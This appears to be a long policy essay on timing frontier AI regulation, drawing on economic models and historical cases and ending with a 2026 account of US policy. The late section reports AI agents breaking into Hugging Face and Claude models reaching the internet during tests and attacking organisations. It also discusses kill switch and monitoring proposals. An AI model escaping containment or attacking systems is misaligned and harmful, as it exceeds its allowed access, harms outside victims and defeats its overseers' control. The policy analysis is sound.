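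As μ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, the condition holds for more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best adoption path is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. In one numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average of 20 years before it arrives. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be trapped, and damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. By the formula, about 3% of sectors should have adopted after 20 years, and about 29% after 30.

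If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because it also makes the damage grow faster, and because most of the benefits then lie so far in the future that a few years' delay hardly reduces the total. When damage is small compared with output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this to the EU AI Act's special treatment of high-risk uses.

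The model fits accidents and dependence better than misuse. In the model, a sector suffers damage only if it uses the technology, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought an AI product. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the parameters behind the 40- and 60-year figures for illustration, and they advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

### When knowledge comes only from use

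The assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, society can find out whether the technology is dangerous without adopting it at all. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced this assumption and got very different results. In the first of his model's two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner is certain to learn whether AI is harmful under full adoption and learns nothing if no one adopts it. Gans compared this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of discovering the harm regardless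 of how widely AI is used.

The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, according to his model with one set of invented numbers. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a harm that exists.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
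|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 27%, expected damage is 1.08 for a benefit of 1, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt AI. A planner who can learn from use and reverse course would accept a small expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe in the second. If nobody can reverse adoption, the planner tries AI in part of the economy. If adoption is irreversible but a laboratory is available, the planner waits for its results in every row.

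Real-world use is the best source of evidence about some harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without such use. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to find problems early enough to limit the damage.

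Learning from use provides almost no reason to adopt AI when the possible harm is catastrophic. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit instead of four times, a planner who cannot learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Learning from use raises that limit to only about 0.19%, even if adoption is fully reversible, because the planner discovers the harm by suffering it. Gans was writing mainly about harms that resemble those of earlier information technology, and he treated catastrophic risk as a separate concern.

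Knowledge about catastrophic AI risks comes from both laboratory tests and use after release. A government can require laboratory tests, such as uplift studies and cyber tests, before a model is released. But users have also found abilities and ways around safeguards that developers missed, and a popular chatbot has more people trying things than any laboratory does. If a company releases a model to a limited number of customers and runs it on its own servers, it gains some of that experience and can still withdraw the model. Even laboratory work carries some risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

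### Limiting the speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning together. In the model, a company scales up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and it either bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. The regulator caps the speed of scaling at the rate it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in from use or from the passage of time.

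Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however its interests differ from society's within the model. The limit stops a company that wants to go faster. A company that chooses to go slower has probably seen bad news or is waiting for more news, and since it is keener on the technology than society is, its hesitation is good for society too. Under an additional technical assumption, their policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later date, which is useful because a government cannot easily bind its successors.

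The speed limit also gives society time to develop vaccines, legal rules or better safety techniques, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result still holds when they include this. But the regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has scaled and stop a company that goes too far. The regime for doing this has to work from the start, and it takes time to set up.

Extra time is useful only if someone does the research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models knowledge about safety as growing mainly when a developer devotes computing power to it. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, would reduce it to 51%. These figures describe an invented scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. Slowing capability research instead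 gives safety work more time, but it also prolongs the period in which people use models that are not yet safe.

### Paying for harm afterwards

A government could also let courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, instead of choosing rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) writes that whether liability or safety regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

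Two of them give some support to liability for frontier AI. Developers know much more about their models than any regulator does, so they are better placed to choose precautions. Courts also get involved only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to check companies all the time. But that work is modest when there are only a handful of frontier developers, and disclosure rules can reduce the gap in knowledge.

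A developer's ability to pay matters most when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would spend no more than that on the precaution. If it also had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, for example because nobody could trace the damage to its model, the figure would fall to $25 million.

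Insurance does not solve this by itself. A company has little reason to insure against losses beyond its assets, because it could never be made to pay for them anyway. A law could require insurance, but the policy would also have a limit, and nobody would have to pay for damage above it.

Liability can still work well for smaller losses. The largest developers could pay for $500 million of damage, SB 1047's threshold for a critical cyberattack, but a start-up with a capable open-weight model might not be able to. A developer's inability to pay is therefore a reason for regulation whenever the possible damage exceeds what that developer owns, which may be well short of a global catastrophe.

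*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk by the right amount on its own. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak when companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans) finds that liability does better than prior restrictions in many cases, but the best approach in its model depends critically on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. For frontier AI, a government could set minimum precautions against the largest losses in advance and leave other losses to the courts.

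### Strong and weak forms of precaution

The precautionary principle is a general rule for acting before there is proof of harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses several versions of it. The strongest prohibits any activity that might endanger public health or safety unless those who want to do it can prove that it is safe. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe, so this version would stop the development of highly capable AI for the foreseeable future.

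Winter and Bullock object that the strong form ignores the harm a prohibition can do. In the worked example, a government following the strong form would pay 30 for a regime even if a danger costing 1,000 had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, which makes the expected loss 1.

Defenders can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic harm. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but doubt that it supports a ban on AI. Research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries, so a ban in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely. AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinite values on both sides, the argument no longer favours caution, and a government must go back to comparing probabilities.

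New technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That record is a reasonable guide to ordinary risks, but it includes only technologies whose failures humanity survived, so it is much weaker evidence about a technology that might cause an unrecoverable loss.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a government may act without proof, but only after weighing the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. The EU endorses a version of this, and the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models invokes it. One objection is that it is too vague to settle any decision, since two governments could follow it and reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the danger differently.

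Defenders of the weak form can answer that it still rules out the common argument that a government should do nothing until someone has proved the danger. In the worked example, there is only a 10% chance that the danger exists, and acting now is still the better choice if the government has only an even chance of being ready after a warning. The weak form also lets a government consider what it might learn by waiting and how hard it would be to repeal a mistaken rule. Winter and Bullock think this version may be compatible with their proposal to build the capacity to regulate first and avoid heavy rules until the need for them is clear.

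## Have other dangerous technologies been regulated before they did harm?

For many earlier technologies, governments also had to choose whether to act early or wait. The United States passed its main drug safety laws after medicines had killed or injured people. Rules on genetic engineering, blinding lasers and human embryo research came before the harm they were meant to prevent. The treaty that protects the ozone layer came when the damage was already under way. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed.

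These seven cases are not a fair sample, because historians pay more attention to notable events than to technologies that never needed a rule or early proposals that nobody took up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* chose its cases in a similar way, looking for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Such cases can help explain how an early rule comes about, but they cannot show how often governments succeed in making one.

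### Drug laws that waited for a disaster

Under the American drug law of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration sent Congress a replacement bill in 1933, but drug makers and advertisers fought it. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their differences, but the bill was still stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981).

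In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol damaged the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1995) reports 105 deaths.

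Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, could seize Massengill's product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the label had read "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. The agency sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons with help from doctors and local officials.

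Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association. According to the FDA's history of the law, the bill had been stalled in Congress for five years. Most of the law was therefore already drafted, but legislators responded to the deaths by adding a section that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

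The new section later spared Americans much of a second disaster. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, noticed German reports of side effects and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She never approved the drug, which caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. But the law barely regulated trials. While the application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant.

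Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. According to the FDA's history of the 1962 law, the hearings began with high prices and patents and then widened. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum, so he told the press about thalidomide. President John F. Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, less than three months after the story broke.

The amendments closed the gap in the rules on trials and stopped drugs from going on sale simply because the FDA had not objected in time. They also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but it addressed older complaints about the industry. A crisis can therefore help legislators pass measures they have already drafted, including some that have little to do with the crisis.

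The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the law for the fall. The figures alone cannot confirm this, because they count useful and useless drugs alike and do not separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in drug research.

Congress acted within months in both cases because it had a bill ready and the victims and the cause were easy to identify, though the 1938 response still came too late for the people who had taken the elixir. Congress was much slower with tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first federal rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966.

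### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object. He feared that such work could put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Nobody knew whether such a bacterium would be dangerous.

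Techniques for joining DNA from different organisms improved quickly, and in July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one gave bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request but everyone observed it.

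About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had little data, but they agreed to resume work on the principle that containment should be part of an experiment's design and match its estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. A riskier experiment would need a more secure laboratory and organisms less able to survive outside it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines in 1976, about two years after the letter. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could make compliance a condition of its grants without a new law. Private companies complied voluntarily.

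The argument continued after the agreement. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of this period, describes half a decade of hearings, draft bills and attempts to get courts to forbid the research. Congress passed no restrictive law. The NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some high schools taught them.

Berg and Singer, who had helped lead the effort, wrote that nobody had documented any hazard to public health from the technology. Scientists later carried out millions of experiments under looser rules without incident, so the original danger was probably small. If the NIH had kept the strict guidelines, this would have been much harder to find out, because the absence of harm could have meant either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

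The case is therefore better evidence that researchers can pause and resume work that looks dangerous than that the pause prevented a disaster. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, Berg himself said that raising the alarm had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

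### Blinding lasers and landmines

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. When it tried again with Switzerland in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then spent several years gathering evidence. It held four expert meetings on how lasers damage the eye, how blindness affects soldiers, and whether a treaty would be useful. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the ICRC, describes this work in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

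The opportunity for a treaty came from a conference that governments had called for 1995 to tighten the rules on landmines. Sweden successfully pressed for wording that would let the conference consider new weapons too. That spring, a Chinese company called Norinco advertised a portable laser meant to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. These products persuaded governments that the danger was close. The United States, the only delegation to oppose a ban in January, changed its policy on 1 September after a critical report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress.

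The conference adopted the ban on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) called this the first time since 1868 that a weapon had been outlawed before its deployment on the battlefield. Britain was a partial exception because it had fitted some warships with a laser dazzler in the early 1980s, though it later abandoned the device.

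Governments reached agreement on banning blinding lasers by keeping the ban narrow. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and attack optical equipment. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the conference dropped the idea. At a 2022 seminar held by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Michael Matheson, a former head of the US delegation to UN talks on conventional weapons, said the limited scope had helped win over reluctant states. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said at the same seminar that governments had avoided discussing in depth how the ban was working because they feared reopening the negotiations.

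The US Army had orders to end its laser programme eight days before the conference adopted the ban, and the Chinese company Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. Both countries could do without the weapon because they had many other ways to disable a soldier.

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995). Armies around the world already relied on mines and held large stocks of them, while almost nobody had the weapon that the conference banned. Collingridge would have predicted these outcomes. The two weapons differed in other ways too, but the comparison is unusually close because the same delegates considered both under the same rules in the same weeks. A treaty banning anti-personnel mines followed in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it.

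### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Scientists could now create and study human embryos in a laboratory, but no British law dealt with this. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a law.

The Warnock report of 1984 proposed a licensing authority and a criminal ban on keeping a research embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and soon after, the embryo can no longer split into twins. The feared harm was moral, so no experiment could settle whether it was real. Some people thought all embryo research was wrong, and others would have allowed it beyond 14 days. The committee could not resolve that dispute, but it gave Parliament a limit that everyone could understand and an inspector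 could check.

Warnock's proposal nearly lost to a stricter one, a 1985 bill to ban embryo research altogether, which won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote but ran out of time. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied rules like Warnock's until Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The statutory regulator began issuing licences in 1991, seven years after Warnock's report.

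The delay did little damage because no laboratory in 1990 could keep a human embryo alive for close to 14 days. Researchers therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting the 14-day limit. Two teams first reached 12 or 13 days in 2016, and they stopped there to comply with the rule. Some scientists now want to extend the limit because it has begun to prevent experiments they are able to do.

### The ozone layer

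In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the upper atmosphere. They argued that sunlight there would release chlorine from the gases, and that each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They predicted this from chemistry, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone.

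The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans were the easiest part of the problem to solve, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays or other gases at little cost. But other countries did less, and the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing.

British scientists reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Models had predicted a much smaller and more gradual loss. Two months earlier, governments had signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in CFCs but gave them a place to negotiate some. In September 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. When they signed, research aircraft were still over Antarctica collecting the measurements that would confirm chlorine as the cause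 of the loss. The Montreal Protocol was therefore a reaction to a visible loss of ozone, but governments agreed to it before scientists had proved the cause.

The Montreal Protocol was easy to tighten. Its members agreed in 1990 to end the production of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists can check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

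The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The 13-year delay between the first warning and the treaty was harmful but not catastrophic, because the damage built up gradually and is reversible.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect all other atomic activities. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating.

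The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy after the bomb had already destroyed two cities, so nobody doubted the harm. The plan was early only in relation to the arms race it was supposed to prevent. It failed because the two sides disagreed about who should act first. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before inspections began, and it refused to give up the veto. Either order would have required one side to surrender an advantage and trust the other to keep its word. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

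Governments eventually built a more limited system that let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. It included an inspection agency, created in 1957, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which took effect in 1970.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people knew | Time taken | Who bore the cost | Checks on compliance | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | A medicine had killed more than 100 people | 5 years from first bill; 8½ months from first reports of deaths | Drug makers | Companies had to apply before selling a drug | Yes, and Congress strengthened it |
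| US drug law, 1962 | A drug had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad | 3 years from first hearings; under 3 months from press reports | Drug makers, and patients if useful drugs came late | Applications and trial reports | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Dangers were plausible, with few data | Immediate pause; 2 years to guidelines | Researchers | Conditions on federal grants | NIH relaxed it as evidence grew |
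| Blinding lasers | The injury was well understood and products were close to sale | 9 years from the 1986 proposal; 12 to entry into force | Arms makers and armies, slightly | None | Yes, with a narrow scope |
| Embryo research | The science was clear but its morality was disputed | 6 years from report to law | Researchers, but hardly at all before 2016 | Licences and inspections | Yes |
| Ozone layer | Theory from 1974; ozone hole from 1985 | 13 years from theory; 2 from discovery of the hole | CFC makers and users | Production records and air measurements | Yes, and members tightened it |
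| Baruch Plan | The bomb's effects were beyond doubt | Never adopted | The US would have lost its monopoly, and others the chance to build bombs | Inspectors in every country | It never began |

The three clearest successes of early regulation (DNA experiments, laser weapons and embryo research) took between two and nine years to produce a formal rule. All three took longer than California's AI law, and two took longer than the EU's. The rules came in time because the danger did not grow while they were being written. Biologists had stopped the DNA experiments, embryos could not survive long enough to reach the rule's time limit, and only a few laser weapons were near production. Frontier models improve too quickly for a government to count on having that much time.

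### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Several of these rules were easier to agree and enforce because few actors were involved. Frontier AI also has few actors for now. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear-related goods that governments control have six to 59 manufacturers each. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous computing power in a few places, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his argument. The argument also applies only to the frontier, since open-weight developers match older frontier models within months.

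The number of actors may matter less than whether anyone has leverage over them. Recombinant DNA research involved far more laboratories, spread across many countries, than there are frontier AI developers, but most of the scientists depended on a few public funders and on their colleagues' good opinion. AI companies raise money from investors, who want them to stay ahead of competitors, so a government would probably need to pass a law to get the same leverage.

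AI differs most from the early successes in how much a ban would require people to give up. Armies gave up a weapon they hardly had, and embryologists gave up experiments they could not perform. A general ban on more capable models would take away the product that frontier developers have staked their businesses on. A rule against a single dangerous use, such as help with making pathogens, would require them to give up far less, and Matheson's account of the laser talks suggests that a narrow rule is also more likely to be agreed.

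For some purposes, a safer AI model can replace a dangerous one. Most customers would not notice if a chatbot refused to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, much as few people minded switching from aerosol cans to pump sprays. Cyber capability is harder to replace, because a model that can find software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker.

There is fairly good agreement on how AI could cause harm through biological or cyber misuse, but little on how humans could lose control of it. The 14-day limit on embryo research suggests that a government can sometimes regulate without such agreement if people accept a clear limit for different reasons. AI law has tried something similar with computing thresholds, but these are less stable than a limit in days because the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year.

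A rule can survive without inspections if nobody badly wants what it forbids, as with blinding lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining it. The convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares the two as restrictions begun by states and by scientists respectively. Frontier AI is closer to biological weapons than to blinding lasers in this respect, since both companies and governments want the most capable models.

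Rivalry between states was enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, even though nuclear weapons met two of the favourable conditions: few actors and an agreed harm. Belfield expects an international regime for AI to take years or decades. He proposes building it in steps and letting countries import the most advanced chips only if they accept the rules. This would give them a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. The incentive would weaken as countries outside the agreement learned to make such chips.

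## Do governments act in time once warning signs appear?

Congress rewrote American drug law within months of the sulfanilamide poisonings, and again within months of the press reports about thalidomide. Both times, a bill was already pending. Political scientists have a theory about why shocks sometimes lead to new laws, and the events of 2026 are a chance to test it on AI.

### Why a shock can change policy

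In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. Occasionally the three come together, usually because of a crisis or a change of government. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. People with a proposal ready can then get it adopted, but the window soon closes, so a group that starts drafting only when it opens will probably miss it.

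Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied the crises themselves, which he called focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, and become known to politicians and the public at about the same time. Oil spills were one of his examples. Congress had argued about liability for spills since the 1970s but passed a comprehensive law only in August 1990, 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

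An opportunity to pass a law does not guarantee that one will pass, or that it will be a good one. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm fades once people realise what a solution would cost and a newer problem comes along. Governments also tend to design their response around the last event. American airports began screening shoes after a man tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, and they restricted liquids after police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives in 2006. Neither measure stopped a man from boarding a flight to Detroit in 2009 with explosives in his underwear.

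### The speed of government in 2020

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, cited the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that governments would not stay indifferent to dangerous AI. He conceded that the US government had struggled with slow crises such as the federal debt, but held that it reacts aggressively when it feels threatened. US authorities did react this way in March 2020, when President Trump declared a national emergency on the 13th, California ordered its residents to stay at home six days later, and Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion before the end of the month.

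The US response to Covid-19 looks slower when measured from the first warning. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January. Trump declared a national emergency 73 days after the WHO learned of the cases. The United States had restricted travel from China in early February, but many of the test kits that its disease control agency sent to laboratories that month did not work properly, so officials could not tell how far the virus had spread.

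Pei, Kandula and Shaman, researchers at Columbia University, estimated in May 2020 that about 36,000 fewer Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 3 May if the same restrictions had begun one week earlier. Their estimate assumes that people would have obeyed just as well a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths, which may be too optimistic. The same difficulty applies to AI, because people may not accept a rule until they have seen the harm it was meant to prevent.

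A week mattered so much because infections were doubling every few days. If they doubled every three days, a week's delay let them grow about fivefold. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled every four months, and at that rate it takes about nine months to grow fivefold. This rough comparison suggests that legislators have months to respond to an AI warning, while health officials had days.

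### The warnings of 2026

The most forceful government action of the year came before the summer's incidents. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern and forced the company to switch off both models for all customers.

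The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The government used existing export control powers, so it needed no new law.

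The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, later also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

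These incidents fit Birkland's description of a focusing event fairly well, since they were sudden and suggested that worse could follow. But officials and the public learned of them only when a company or a victim chose to disclose them, and not always at the same time.

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote a warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed.

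### Washington before the elections

Congress produced proposals quickly. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives the same date for the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on audits and emergency powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates that bill to June, before the intrusion. If the June date is right, its sponsors had a proposal ready when the problem appeared, as Kingdon would have advised.

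More bills followed. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities or can dominate people. On 9 September two House members announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents.

None of them became law before the elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump wrote the next day that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax". Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, demanded immediate action. The House had one working week left before it recessed until after the November vote. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially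 shut".

The calendar was only part of the reason. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reported that Republicans disagreed among themselves, and that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber from January. A party that expects to win has a reason to pass up a chance to legislate now and hope for a better one later.

Trump chose an agreement with the companies instead. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers:

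- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks whether this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The outside check would be a change for companies that now judge much of their own safety work. But the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. Neither document created a duty that an agency could enforce against a developer.

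The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did have powers it could use. Its inquiry began in the summer and became public a day after the accord, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before for allegedly breaking consumer protection law.

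Consumer law is poorly suited to this purpose. It can punish a company for misleading its customers about safety. But Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in, and a company that described its risks honestly might not have broken any consumer rule.

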